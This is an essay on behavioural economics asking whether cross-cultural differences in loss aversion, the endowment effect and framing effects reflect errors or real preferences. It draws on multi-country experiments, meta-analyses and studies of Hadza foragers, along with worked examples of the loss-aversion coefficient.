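# Whether Choice Anomalies That Vary by Culture Are Errors or Genuine Preferences

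## The choice patterns in dispute and what it means to call one an error

Economists usually describe a rational person as someone who ranks the possible outcomes of a choice, keeps to that ranking however the options are worded, and picks the highest-ranked outcome available. Over several decades, psychologists and economists have collected regular patterns of choice that do not fit this description. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, count a result as an anomaly if it is hard to rationalise within the standard approach, or if it fits only under implausible assumptions. A choice anomaly in this sense is a departure from a theory, which leaves open whether the people who choose this way are making a mistake. That question is harder to answer when the strength of the pattern differs between populations, because the difference might lie in skill or in values.

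### Four patterns

Reference dependence means judging an outcome as a gain or loss from some starting point rather than by the final state it leaves. If two colleagues both earn 50,000 this year, the one who earned 40,000 last year is pleased and the one who earned 60,000 is not. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, write that people think of a $20 bet as winning or losing $20, and hardly ever as a move between two levels of total wealth. Tversky and Kahneman (1991), in *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, report that moving the starting point often reverses what people prefer.

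Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than an equal gain. Most of the undergraduates in one of Kahneman and Tversky's samples refused to stake $10 on a coin toss unless they could win at least $30.

The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more when one owns it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990), in *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, randomly divided 77 Canadian students into three groups. Sellers received a coffee mug and stated the least they would accept for it (willingness to accept, or WTA). Buyers stated the most they would pay for one (willingness to pay, or WTP). Choosers marked, at each of a series of prices, whether they would rather receive a mug or the cash. The median values were $7.12 for sellers, $2.87 for buyers and $3.12 for choosers. Sellers and choosers faced the same decision, since both would go home with either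 a mug or money, yet sellers valued the mug at more than twice as much. The usual explanation is loss aversion, since sellers count giving up the mug as a loss while choosers count getting one as a gain.

The endowment effect may depend little on legal ownership. In *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect*, Reb and Connolly (2007) found the effect among students in Singapore, who valued a chocolate bar at an average of 1.79 Singapore dollars if they both possessed and owned it and 1.29 if they did neither. When the experimenters varied possession and ownership separately, having the bar on one's desk raised its value, but legally owning it made no significant difference.

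A framing effect is a change in choice caused by a change in how the same options are described. Kahneman and Tversky asked 152 people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain option. A second group of 155 read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Only 22 per cent of them chose the certain option, which now said that 400 people would die.

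### One gamble, two populations

The simplest way to write down loss aversion is a value function with a kink at the starting point:

v(x) = x for gains (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = λx for losses (x < 0)

Here x is the change from the starting point, and λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. A person with λ = 1 has no loss aversion. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, use a fuller version in which each extra dollar matters less as gains or losses grow, and people also distort probabilities. They fitted it to the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford and obtained a median λ of 2.25. In the same experiment, the median student required a possible gain of $202 to offset an equal chance of losing $100, which corresponds to a λ of about 2 in the simple function.

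Now take a gamble on a fair coin that wins 150 or loses 100. Its value to someone with loss aversion λ is

½ × 150 − ½ × λ × 100 = 75 − 50λ.

The gamble's average monetary payoff is +25 for everyone. In population A, where the typical λ is 1.3, the gamble is worth 75 − 65 = +10, and people accept it. In population B, where the typical λ is 2.0, it is worth 75 − 100 = −25, and people refuse it. People switch from accepting to refusing when λ rises above 1.5. Both populations are invented, and how much real populations differ is an empirical question.

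Standard theory allows people to dislike risk because extra money matters less to a person who already has more, but this cannot plausibly explain B. Ert and Erev (2013), in *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk*, recount the economist Matthew Rabin's argument that if someone refused an even chance to win $11 or lose $10 because of the declining usefulness of wealth, that person would also have to refuse an even chance to win a billion dollars or lose $100.

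Similar arithmetic applies to B's gamble. Suppose a person cares only about final wealth, values each extra unit no more than the one before, and would refuse the gamble at any level of wealth. Refusal means that the next 150 units are worth no more in total than the last 100, so a unit at the top of this 250-unit range is worth at most two-thirds as much as one at the bottom. The value of an extra unit therefore falls by at least a third with every 250 units of added wealth. At today's value per unit, all possible future gains together are worth no more than 750 units, while a loss of 600 is equivalent to losing at least 850. Such a person would not risk 600 on a coin toss for any prize. Few people are like that, which is why loss aversion better describes B's refusal and why the refusal counts as an anomaly.

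### What "error" can mean

Someone who calls B's refusal an error may mean that B believes something false about the gamble, that B's choices violate an axiom of consistency, or that they work against B's own aims. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true of a person when the others are not.

A false belief is the easiest of the three to define. In *Behavioral Public Economics*, Bernheim and Taubinsky (2018) sort objections to a choice into four kinds: the person misunderstands which options are available, misunderstands what they lead to, fails to pick the best one, or pursues the wrong objective. They don't count the last as a mistake, because it is a disagreement between the analyst and the chooser about what makes a good life. They call a choice mistaken if the person would choose differently under some other menu or wording, and if this choice, unlike the other, rests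 on an understanding of the options that is contradicted by the available information.

A member of B can correctly state the odds, both payoffs and the average gain of 25, and still refuse the gamble. Given λ = 2.0, the gamble is worth −25 and staying put is worth 0, so refusing is also the better option by B's own weighting. The only remaining objection is to the weighting itself. Kahneman and Tversky likewise presume that people are entitled to their own values. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler go further for the endowment effect and call many gaps between WTA and WTP "far from being a mistake". Part of their evidence comes from a control in which students, before trading mugs and pens, traded tokens that the experimenters would redeem for a stated sum. Across the first four experiments, the token markets reached 91 per cent of the volume that theory predicts, and the markets for goods only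 31 per cent. Confusion about the rules or a habit of haggling should have reduced trading in both. The control is weaker against the possibility that people simply find it hard to work out what a mug is worth to them, since only the tokens had a stated value.

*Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tests that possibility for gambles. Oprea described each gamble as 100 boxes containing sums of money. In the ordinary version, a subject receives the contents of one box drawn at random. In the "deterministic mirror", the subject receives the average of all the boxes, so there is no risk. The mirror of the gamble above would have 50 boxes holding 150 and 50 holding −100, and would pay exactly 25, so a subject who chose nothing instead would give up 25 for certain. Yet Oprea's subjects undervalued mirrors in the way that loss-averse people undervalue gambles, and those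 who undervalued mirrors more also undervalued real gambles more. Oprea concludes that much apparent loss aversion is misvaluation of complicated options, and that welfare analysis should not accommodate it.

A subject who overlooked the change in the payment rule would produce the same data, although Oprea used examples and comprehension questions to guard against this. Even if the result holds in full, it does not show that every member of B is mistaken. It does suggest a way to tell which members are. Someone who takes the mirror but refuses the gamble has understood the sums and dislikes the risk of losing, while someone who refuses both has probably misjudged what is on offer. We can therefore safely say that B need not be mistaken about the options, but claiming that B is not mistaken would require checking, person by person if possible.

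Choices can only be inconsistent with each other, so a single refusal cannot violate an axiom. Kahneman and Tversky identify two principles that all analyses of rational choice share. Dominance requires choosing an option that is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Invariance requires preferences to stay the same when the options are described in equivalent ways. People's answers to their disease problem violate invariance. They remark that people who saw both versions were puzzled by their own answers and wanted to be consistent, but were still swayed by each wording.

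B's weighting leads to this sort of trouble when combined with certain other habits. Suppose a member of B who owns 1,000 is told that the choice is between keeping 1,000 and an even chance of 1,150 or 900. If the new wording leads that person to think in totals and see no loss, the gamble is worth 1,025, and they accept what they refused before. Or suppose they are offered two of the gambles on the same toss, one paying 150 on heads and costing 100 on tails, the other the reverse. If they judge the gambles one at a time, they value each at −25 and refuse both. Together the gambles pay 50 whichever way the coin lands, so they have declined a certain 50. Kahneman and Tversky found people doing something very close to this. When 150 respondents faced two decisions side by side, 73 per cent chose a pair of options that was worse in every respect than a pair they had passed over. When other respondents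 were shown the combined results, all of them chose the better pair.

Members of A show the same inconsistencies as B if the prize falls from 150 to 120. The gamble is then worth 60 − 65 = −5 to them, so they refuse it, but they accept it when thinking in totals. They also turn down a certain 20 when two opposite versions of the gamble come one at a time. By the standard of consistency, A and B differ in how often they err and how much money they lose as a result. The fault also seems to lie less in λ itself than in letting the wording set the starting point and judging each gamble alone. A person who dropped both habits could keep λ = 2.0 and break neither principle.

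The remaining charge is that members of B fail by their own aims. Suppose a member of B wants above all to have more money at the end of the year and refuses this gamble every week. The 52 refusals give up 1,300 on average, so they fail by that aim even though each rests on true beliefs. A neighbour who makes the same choices may care a good deal about not having to go home and report a loss, and refusing serves that aim. The same doubt applies to A, whose members may accept the gamble and then find that losing 100 hurts far more than they expected.

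Deciding whether a choice is an error requires knowing the person's aims, which analysts may try to infer from the choices themselves. Bernheim and Taubinsky call the result a circularity trap, in which the analyst finds biased choices by looking for conflicts with true preferences, and finds true preferences by looking at unbiased choices. Avoiding the trap requires another kind of evidence, such as what people understood when they chose.

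### From choice to welfare

Economists need to know whether a choice pattern is an error because they ordinarily infer what is good for people from what people choose. According to Bernheim and Taubinsky, this practice assumes that each person is the best judge of their own well-being, that a single stable set of preferences governs those judgements, and that people choose what they judge to be best. An economist who accepts these assumptions can conclude that the gamble is good for A and bad for B without deciding how much losses ought to matter.

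Suppose a government is considering replacing a fixed benefit with one that pays, with equal chances, 150 more or 100 less. On the standard reading, it should make the change in A but not in B. An official who regards loss aversion as an error will favour the change in both, since everyone gains 25 on average, and will override the choice that people in B would have made. Some real cases involve much larger gaps between the value people put on losses and gains. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler cite Thaler's earlier finding that people demanded ten to a hundred times as much to accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of sudden death as they would pay to remove an identical risk. Those who valued environmental damage had conventionally been advised that the choice between these two measures, willingness to accept (WTA) and willingness to pay (WTP), made little practical difference. If the gap is a genuine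 preference, a regulator who uses WTP to value a loss badly undervalues it, and if the gap is an error, using WTA overvalues it.

The anomalies cast doubt on each of the premises. Framing effects suggest that people either lack a single stable set of preferences or do not reliably act on it. The kind of misvaluation Oprea describes suggests that people sometimes misjudge their options. An economist can settle whether such choices are errors by deciding what people care about. B is biased by construction if only the money counts, but not if the sting of losing is also part of the outcome. Bernheim and Taubinsky point out that this approach can rationalise almost any behaviour, so the justification for counting some things and not others has to come from outside the choices.

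If A accepts and B refuses, one of them, both, or neither may be wrong. The claim that B alone is wrong is the hardest to defend, though it comes most easily to an observer from A. If losses should weigh no more than gains, λ should be 1, and A also departs from that value, as its refusal of the smaller prize shows. Calling only B's choice an error would require a reason to draw the line somewhere between 1.3 and 2.0, and the theory of rational choice provides none.

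## How far the patterns differ between populations

There is fairly good evidence that people in most countries depart from standard theory in the same direction. Writers often conflate this with a second claim, that the degree of departure differs between countries. The evidence on degree is much harder to interpret, which matters because the dispute over whether these departures are errors or preferences is largely about degree.

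### A shared direction

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory, their account of how people judge gains, losses and probabilities, after putting 20 hypothetical choices to students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri (2020) and an international team repeated 17 of these choices with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the sums of money. The original respondents had shown a clear preference on 16 of the 17 questions, and the pooled new answers showed the same preference on 15 of those. The theory rests mainly on comparisons between pairs of questions, and 12 of 13 comparisons gave the same result as before. Five of the six effects Kahneman and Tversky described, including the framing effect, appeared in all 19 countries. The weakest was the reflection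 effect, a tendency to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to seek it when choosing between losses, which appeared in 73 per cent of the tests.

In the same answers, about 77 per cent of the effects were smaller than in 1979, and effect sizes differed between countries on every question by more than sampling error would explain. These differences do not divide Western from non-Western countries. All 13 comparisons held in Australia, mainland China and Hong Kong, 11 held in the United States, and 10 held in Bulgaria and Chile. This ranking means little, because a comparison counted as holding only if it was statistically significant, and Bulgaria and Chile had two of the smaller samples (127 and 145 people). Success rates also varied more between questions (15 to 100 per cent) than between countries (69 to 94 per cent).

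Ruggeri's team did not estimate λ, and their sample was narrow. Of the 19 countries, 14 are European and none is in Africa or South Asia, and two-thirds of the respondents had a university education. Rieger, Wang and Hens (2015) surveyed people in 53 countries for *Risk Preferences Around the World*. In every country, the average respondent avoided risk over gains and sought it over losses, though how cautious respondents were differed significantly between countries.

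The most careful comparison of loss aversion itself is in *All over the map* (l'Haridon and Vieider, 2019), which reports one experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries. The students chose between gambles and sure amounts for real money, with sums adjusted for local prices and expected earnings of about €18. Loss aversion was measured with a single gamble that offered an even chance of winning €20 or losing some amount, which decreased down the page from €20 to €3. The first version a student accepted showed the largest loss that student would risk for an even chance of €20. The estimated loss aversion coefficient, λ, was above 1 in all 30 countries.

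That result calls for some caution. The list contained no loss bigger than the gain, so a student who would have risked €25 to win €20 had no way to show it. A student who switched at a random point on the list would, on average, have accepted a loss of about €11.50, close to the actual averages of €11.36 for men and €10.75 for women. Few students are likely to have answered at random, but this list can't distinguish careless answers from loss aversion. The students were also losing money that the experimenters had just given them, which may hurt less than losing their own. Even the direction of the endowment effect may not be universal, since the more isolated Hadza foragers of Tanzania seem not to show it.

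### How much λ varies

*Supplement to "All over the map"* (l'Haridon and Vieider, 2019) reports estimates of loss aversion (λ) by country, with American men as the baseline at 1.61. The estimate is 1.47 for Germany, 1.71 for China, 2.46 for Ethiopia and 2.75 for Nigeria. Of the 29 other countries, 13 differ from the United States by more than chance would readily explain, and all 13 have a higher λ. Loss aversion tends to be higher in poorer countries.

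The British estimate does not fit this pattern. At 2.86 it is higher than Nigeria's and close to the highest of all, Nicaragua's 2.88. Australia's is 1.49. Three rich, English-speaking countries span almost the whole range, so translation cannot be the reason. Sample size cannot explain it either, because the 95 per cent interval for the gap between Britain and the United States runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. Something else must set the British students apart, perhaps who volunteered or how the sessions were run. The same factor could also affect the estimates for countries where a high λ seems easier to explain and so attracts less suspicion.

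Other researchers have linked λ to culture, using scores that the social psychologist Geert Hofstede devised to compare countries. Individualism is roughly how far people put themselves before their group, power distance is how readily they accept hierarchy, and masculinity is how much a society values competition and distinct roles for men and women. Wang, Rieger and Hens (2020), in *The Impact of Culture on Loss Aversion*, used the 53-country survey and found higher loss aversion where individualism, power distance and masculinity were higher. Economic conditions seemed to matter much less. Xie, Hwang and Pantelous (2018), in *Loss aversion around the world*, inferred λ from how pension funds in 31 OECD countries divided their money among assets, instead of using questionnaires. They found that individualism was the only Hofstede dimension associated with higher loss aversion, and that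 loss aversion rose with wealth.

So the studies differ on whether poor populations are more loss averse than rich ones: λ falls with national wealth among students, rises with it among pension funds, and is only weakly related to economic conditions in the 53-country survey. The first two findings could both be true. Nearly all OECD countries are well off, so the pension data are of little use for comparing rich and poor countries, and a fund's investments may reflect national regulations and its managers' habits more than its members' feelings.

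The findings on individualism agree better, and Xie and colleagues also report that their estimates of λ resemble those from the 53-country survey. But a correlation between countries has only as many data points as there are countries, however many people answered. With 53 countries, a correlation of about 0.27 passes the usual 5 per cent significance test, and with 31 it must be about 0.36. A researcher who tests four unrelated cultural scores against random noise will find at least one "significant" link about 19 per cent of the time. Neighbouring countries also share languages, religions and institutions, so there are fewer independent cases than countries.

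In the 30-country experiment, l'Haridon and Vieider put Hofstede-style questions to each student, so they could also test whether the more individualistic students within a country were more loss averse than their classmates. They were not, and power distance made no detectable difference either. Of the three traits that Wang and colleagues identified, only masculinity was related to λ among individuals. The two sets of results do not strictly conflict, since living in an individualistic society may affect everyone there, whatever their own views. But the individual results count against the simple explanation that people weigh losses heavily because they personally hold certain values.

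### What a country's λ contains

In practice, λ is what remains after a model has accounted for everything else, so its value depends on the model. All these comparisons treat it as something researchers can observe directly in people's choices.

In the 30-country data, even the comparison between men and women depends on how loss aversion, λ, is defined. One definition divides a gain by the largest loss a person will accept alongside it. For a gain of €20, λ is then 20/11.36 = 1.76 for men and 20/10.75 = 1.86 for women, so women are more loss averse. A second definition allows each extra euro to matter less than the last. Based on their choices between gains, €20 is worth 14.77 units to women and 16.18 to men, while their largest acceptable losses are worth 11.17 and 11.55 units respectively. λ is then 1.32 for women and 1.40 for men, so women are less loss averse. They are also less loss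 averse under a third definition, which lets people distort probabilities but assumes they do so in the same way for gains and losses. Under a fourth, which lets the distortion differ between gains and losses, there is no difference between the sexes. Researchers use all four definitions and have not agreed on which is correct.

The same problem affects countries. In the main model of l’Haridon and Vieider, a person is indifferent to an even chance of winning G or losing L when

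w⁺ × G = w⁻ × λ × L, so that λ = (w⁺ / w⁻) × (G / L).

Here w⁺ is the weight the person gives to an even chance of a gain, and w⁻ is the weight they give to an even chance of a loss. Both are 0.5 for someone who treats probabilities at face value. The ratio G/L comes from the gamble that mixes a gain with a loss, while the two weights come from gambles that involve only gains or only losses.

The published estimates imply that w⁺ is about 0.46 and w⁻ about 0.50 for American men, and about 0.53 and 0.43 for Nigerian men. The Nigerians are bolder than the Americans when only gains or only losses are at stake, so the model requires a high λ to explain why they are not as bold when a gamble combines the two. The ratio w⁺/w⁻ therefore raises the Nigerian λ and lowers the American one, regardless of how the two groups treat the mixed gamble.

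The table shows how much this matters for men in eight countries. The first two columns of figures are l'Haridon and Vieider's estimates, the first from their main model and the second from a fuller one in which the value of extra money can also change. The last column applies the formula in reverse to the main model's estimates to find the gain that would make up for an even chance of losing 100.

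| Country | λ, main model | λ, fuller model | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 1.47 | 1.11 | 165 |
| United States | 1.61 | 1.31 | 177 |
| China | 1.71 | 1.50 | 180 |
| Malaysia | 2.21 | 1.97 | 215 |
| Ethiopia | 2.46 | 2.23 | 196 |
| Nigeria | 2.75 | 2.81 | 221 |
| United Kingdom | 2.86 | 2.25 | 226 |
| Nicaragua | 2.88 | 2.38 | 218 |

In the main model, Nigeria's λ is 71 per cent higher than America's, but Nigerians need a gain only 25 per cent larger. Ethiopia has a much higher λ than China, yet the gains the two groups need differ by less than a tenth. Ethiopians have a higher λ than Malaysians in both models but need a smaller gain.

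In the fuller model, the United States and Malaysia have almost exactly the λ values of populations A and B. A and B differed on whether to accept an even chance of winning 150 or losing 100, but a typical student in any of the eight countries would refuse it. The gain people need before they accept a gamble is therefore the better guide to what they will accept. Economists still need λ to measure how much losses matter to people apart from how they feel about chance, but they have to trust the model used to estimate it.

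### Stakes, noise and region

The 53-country survey's questions were hypothetical, which is an obvious worry, and l'Haridon and Vieider raise two more specific problems. First, the survey asked what people would pay for a chance to win. Someone who pays for a ticket can lose its price, so questions meant to be about gains also involved losses. Second, the survey had too few questions to estimate separately how people distort probabilities for gains and for losses, so anyone calculating λ from the answers had to assume that the two distortions were the same. The comparison of men and women shows that an assumption of this kind can reverse a result.

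The use of hypothetical money may be the smallest of these problems. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.82 to 2.10. In their 2021 discussion-paper version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, studies with real money gave a λ only 0.04 lower than those with hypothetical money, and the interval around that difference easily includes zero.

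Region makes little difference to loss aversion. After adjusting for study design, Brown and colleagues find that the loss aversion coefficient, λ, in North America, Asia and South America is within about 0.05 of its level in Europe. In Africa it is 0.19 lower than in Europe, with an interval from 0.44 lower to 0.10 higher. In Oceania it is 0.40 lower, the only regional gap that is clearly different from zero. On this evidence, African populations are, if anything, less loss averse than Europeans, but in the 30-country experiment, participants in Nigeria and Ethiopia were much more loss averse than those in Germany and France.

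I would not give much weight to either result as a description of Africa. Only 8 of the 185 studies in the pooled data took place there, compared with 134 in Europe and North America. One paper contributed 53 estimates based on the 53-country survey, so the survey's weaknesses probably carry over into the regional figures. Differences between papers account for about 84 per cent of the variation among the estimates that have a known margin of error. Some of this variation must come from real differences between populations, because most papers cover a single country. But it also includes any differences in how researchers measured λ, and nobody can separate the two by comparing one team's Ghanaian farmers with another team's Dutch students.

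Noise in the answers also makes populations harder to compare. In the 30-country experiment, the random element in Nigerian answers was more than twice as large as in American ones. On the list that measured loss aversion, random answers would pull a group's average towards an acceptable loss of €11.50, which is close to the American figure, so noise probably hid part of the gap between Nigeria and the United States in the loss people will accept. Its effect on λ is harder to predict, because noise also affects the estimates of w⁺ and w⁻.

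### Differences within a country

A gap between two countries may only reflect who took part if groups within the same country differ as much. Vieider, Chmura and colleagues (2014), in *Within- versus between-country differences in risk attitudes*, tested this by running the same experiment with 204 students in Beijing and Shanghai and 145 on two campuses in Addis Ababa. After adjusting for sex, age and field of study, they found that λ was 0.16 lower in Beijing than in Shanghai and 0.06 higher on one Ethiopian campus than on the other. Neither gap was distinguishable from zero. The gap between China and Ethiopia was 0.88.

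This is evidence that differences between countries are not just a result of which students were recruited, but it is stronger for China than for Ethiopia. There were so few Ethiopian students that the true gap between their campuses could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.8, and the upper end is nearly as large as the gap between the countries. All four groups were university students in large cities, so the comparison shows that one group of students can stand in for another, at least in China, but not that students can stand in for the rest of the population.

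In the United States, students apparently cannot stand in for the general public in studies of loss aversion. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered people an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, with real money at stake. The bet loses a dollar on average, and in the simple model only someone whose λ, the weight on losses relative to gains, is below 10/12, or 0.83, would take it. Chapman's team call anyone with a λ below 1 loss tolerant. The bet was accepted by 28 per cent of students at the University of Pittsburgh and 60 per cent of a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Experts asked to predict these rates were close for the students, at 31 per cent, but expected only 30 per cent of the public to accept.

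One bet cannot separate loss aversion from a general attitude to risk, so the team also estimated each person's λ from a series of questions that adapted to earlier answers. Across three representative measurements, 57, 47 and 55 per cent of Americans were loss tolerant, compared with 32, 22 and 16 per cent of students. A general taste for gambling does not explain the difference, because the public was more cautious than the students when nothing could be lost. In that case, 39 per cent of the public preferred an even chance of $15 to a sure $5.90, compared with 49 per cent of students.

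Inattention is a more serious possibility, because people who click at random will accept about half of all bad bets, and acceptance was more common among those with low cognitive ability. But Chapman and colleagues found similar results after removing the respondents who seemed least attentive. People's λ was also about as stable over time as other measured preferences. Loss-tolerant people reported more gambling and held more of their assets in stocks, links that random clicking would not produce.

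These results conflict with the pooled estimates, in which members of the general public are, if anything, slightly more loss averse than students. Chapman and colleagues attribute at least part of the conflict to the gambles that earlier researchers offered. None of the 56 gambles in one well-known study of the general population lost money on average, so the study could not detect strong loss tolerance. The 30-country list had a similar gap. But the gambles cannot explain the whole conflict, because Chapman's team used nearly the same method for students and the public and still found a large difference.

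About half of Americans fall on each side of 1, so the median λ for the American public must be close to 1. American students in the 30-country experiment had a λ of 1.61. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap of about 0.6 is as large as the one between American and Malaysian students. University students are a smaller and more privileged group in some countries than in others, so the gap between students and the public could also vary by country. A ranking of countries by their students may therefore not match a ranking by their general populations. An official who relied on the student result and assumed that Americans are loss averse would be wrong about roughly half of the people affected.

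## What produces the differences, and whether the cause settles the question

Whether a difference between two populations reflects an error may depend on what causes the difference. For example, someone who refuses a gamble because nobody would help them after a loss may have judged it correctly. Researchers have proposed four main causes: how closely people connect possessions with themselves, how much they share and trade, whether relatives would help them after a loss, and how risky a gamble seems to them.

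### Possessions and the self

Psychologists report that people in Western countries tend to see themselves favorably (self-enhancement), while self-criticism is more common in East Asia. If people extend their view of themselves to the things they own, owning a mug should raise its value to the owner more in the West, so the endowment effect should be larger there.

Psychologists tested this prediction in four experiments, published in 2010, with students in the United States, Canada, China and Japan. They randomly assigned students to be buyers or sellers, as in the Canadian mug experiment. Each student said whether they would trade at each price on a list, and the psychologists carried out the answer for one price drawn at random, so nobody could gain by haggling. The table shows the average prices.

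| Object and currency | Group | Buyers | Sellers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, US dollars | European American | 1.78 | 5.02 | 3.24 |
| Mug, US dollars | Asian and Asian American | 3.08 | 4.68 | 1.60 |
| Chocolates, Canadian dollars | European Canadian | 2.91 | 5.89 | 2.98 |
| Chocolates, Canadian dollars | Asian and Asian Canadian | 3.21 | 4.87 | 1.66 |
| Mug, yuan | Chinese, after writing about being unique | 14.38 | 31.00 | 16.62 |
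| Mug, yuan | Chinese, no essay | 16.82 | 24.88 | 8.06 |
| Mug, yuan | Chinese, after writing about friendships | 17.07 | 22.18 | 5.11 |
| Mug, Canadian dollars | European Canadian, after writing that it mattered | 2.57 | 5.73 | 3.16 |
| Mug, Canadian dollars | Japanese, after writing that it mattered | 6.09 | 4.94 | −1.15 |
| Mug, Canadian dollars | European Canadian, after writing that it did not matter | 2.21 | 3.33 | 1.12 |
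| Mug, Canadian dollars | Japanese, after writing that it did not matter | 2.56 | 4.13 | 1.57 |

The first two experiments each took place on a single campus, and in both, the gap between sellers and buyers was about half as large among students of Asian descent. Nearly all the Asian students in the chocolate experiment were Canadian citizens, so family background probably mattered more than the country they lived in.

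The Chinese experiment is the best evidence that ideas about the self are a cause, because students were randomly assigned to write about either what made them unique or their friendships. The gap was about three times as large among those who wrote about what made them unique. Writing about friendships made no detectable difference compared with writing nothing, perhaps because these students already thought of themselves in terms of their relationships.

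In the last experiment, students in Canada and Japan spent five minutes writing about why a mug mattered to them or why it did not. Among those who wrote about why it mattered, Canadians showed a large endowment effect, while Japanese buyers offered more than Japanese sellers asked. This reversal was small enough to be due to chance, but the difference between the two nationalities was not. Among those who wrote about why it did not matter, the nationalities hardly differed.

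The psychologists concluded that self-critical people lack the usual tendency to like a thing more when they associate it with themselves. The prices only loosely support this. Japanese sellers asked for slightly more after writing that the mug mattered, and the gap between sellers' and buyers' prices disappeared because buyers' offers more than doubled. Buyers' offers also account for about four-fifths of the difference between the two American groups. If ownership explains the effect, the differences should appear mainly in sellers' prices, as they do in the second and third experiments. The samples were small, with about 14 students in each Japanese group, and the main result was barely statistically significant in three of the four experiments.

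Later experiments support the prediction in part. Collard, Walford and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship Between Endowment and Ownership Effects in Memory Across Cultures*, had each student act as both buyer and seller. Students in Bristol asked an average of £6.59 for their own set of household items and offered £5.02 for a similar set belonging to the experimenter. Students in Tokyo asked 719 yen and offered 694, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The British students with the largest gaps also tended to be better at remembering which items in a separate task were theirs, which makes sense if both effects come from paying attention to the self.

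However, Collard and colleagues analysed the two countries' prices separately, so they did not test whether the British gap was larger than the Japanese one. They also did not measure culture. Each student named a price, so some of the British gap could come from students making opening offers, whereas the researchers note that haggling with an individual seller is generally unacceptable in Japan.

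The setting may matter as well. Gobel, Ong and Harris (2014), in *A Culture-by-Context Analysis of Endowment Effects*, asked students to imagine owning or buying a mug for use either at home or in an open-plan office. Asian students in London showed a clear endowment effect for the home mug, which owners valued at £5.37 and buyers at £2.89. They showed no clear effect for the office mug, which owners valued at £4.42 and buyers at £3.77. In a second experiment, British students showed the effect in both settings, and Malaysian students showed a significant effect only in the home setting.

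Malaysian owners valued the office mug at 1.9 times what buyers would pay, compared with 2.0 times for the British. The British gap was statistically significant and the Malaysian gap fell just short, but a rough calculation from the published estimates finds no clear difference between the two. The results therefore don't show that the Malaysians had no endowment effect at the office. Gobel and colleagues show more convincingly that the size of the effect within one population can depend on how people expect to use a thing.

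If the self-based explanation is right, the endowment effect may express a value. An owner can know that the next mug on the shelf is identical and still care about keeping this one. In *Individualism and the Extended-Self*, Gjersoe, Newman and colleagues (2014) found that Americans valued authentic objects connected with a particular person, such as a sweater or an artwork, more than Indians did, but Indians valued a dinosaur bone and a moon rock as much as Americans did. If Americans simply liked genuine articles more, they would have valued the bone and the rock more too, so the difference seems to lie in how much people care about the link to a person.

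An owner's tie between an object and the self can also involve a false belief, such as that their mug is better made than the identical ones beside it. The Chinese essays raise a different doubt. If the topic of a short essay can change a seller's price by 9 yuan, that price is weak evidence of any settled concern.

People in individualistic societies also do not have stronger ties to every kind of object. Marsh, Gil and Kanngiesser (2022), in *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, had 128 children aged five and six in Bristol and Pune assemble a toy monster, then divide coins between objects to show how much they valued each one. Children in both cities valued a monster they had made above an identical copy. The effect did not weaken among British children who built the toy with a partner, though the researchers had expected it to.

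### Sharing and contact with markets

The Hadza are hunter-gatherers around Lake Eyasi in northern Tanzania. They divide food almost equally among everyone in a camp and own little beyond what they can carry. Someone with two knives can expect a person with none to demand one. Owning something therefore gives a Hadza person less control over it than it would give someone in Bristol or Chicago.

Apicella, Azevedo and colleagues compared isolated Hadza camps with camps near the village of Mangola, where tourists had begun to visit regularly, in *Evolutionary Origins of the Endowment Effect* (2014). Hadza near the village sell bows and arrows to tourists and buy food and other goods. The researchers gave each of 91 adults one of two packets of biscuits, chosen at random, and offered to swap it for the other. They then did the same with two lighters. Because chance decided who received what,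 about half of the people should have received the item they liked less and traded it.

People in the isolated camps traded 53 per cent of the time, close to that prediction, while people in the exposed camps traded only 25 per cent of the time. The difference remained when the researchers put both items on the ground and tossed a coin to assign one, so that nobody was holding an item when deciding. Apicella and colleagues also considered whether people more attached to their possessions had moved towards the village. This seems unlikely, because fewer than 4 per cent of social ties linked the exposed camps to the isolated camps on the far side of the lake.

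The result comes from only eight camps, and exposure varied between camps rather than within them. People would also trade half the time if they had no preference between the items and chose on a whim. The researchers argue that the Hadza valued both biscuits and lighters, but someone can want a lighter without caring which one they get.

Apicella and colleagues warn against concluding that markets caused the endowment effect. The exposed Hadza had also encountered new goods, watched Westerners deal with one another, and been introduced to payment for work and to different ideas about ownership. Both groups come from the same food-sharing culture, so sharing cannot explain the difference by itself unless contact with the village had weakened the practice.

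Evidence from traders in the United States makes it even harder to explain the endowment effect simply by exposure to markets. A 2003 experiment found that the most experienced sports card dealers did not show the effect, at least partly because of their experience rather than the kind of person who becomes a dealer. The effect therefore appeared among people with some market contact, but not among those with almost none or a great deal.

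Engelmann and Hollard (2010), in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the "Endowment Effect"*, suggest why market experience might remove the effect. They distinguish uncertainty about which good one prefers from uncertainty about trading itself, and conjecture that the second matters more. On this account, inexperienced people keep what they have because a trade might go wrong, and they need not value the object more because they own it. The Hadza near Mangola might have learned similar caution from dealing with strangers.

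Such caution could be sensible in a village market where traders often cheat, but lead someone in an experiment to keep the less useful lighter. That choice is a mistake by the person's own aims, though the habit behind it may serve them well overall. The mistake would be a poor reason for an official to discourage the habit, which also protects the person against bad bargains.

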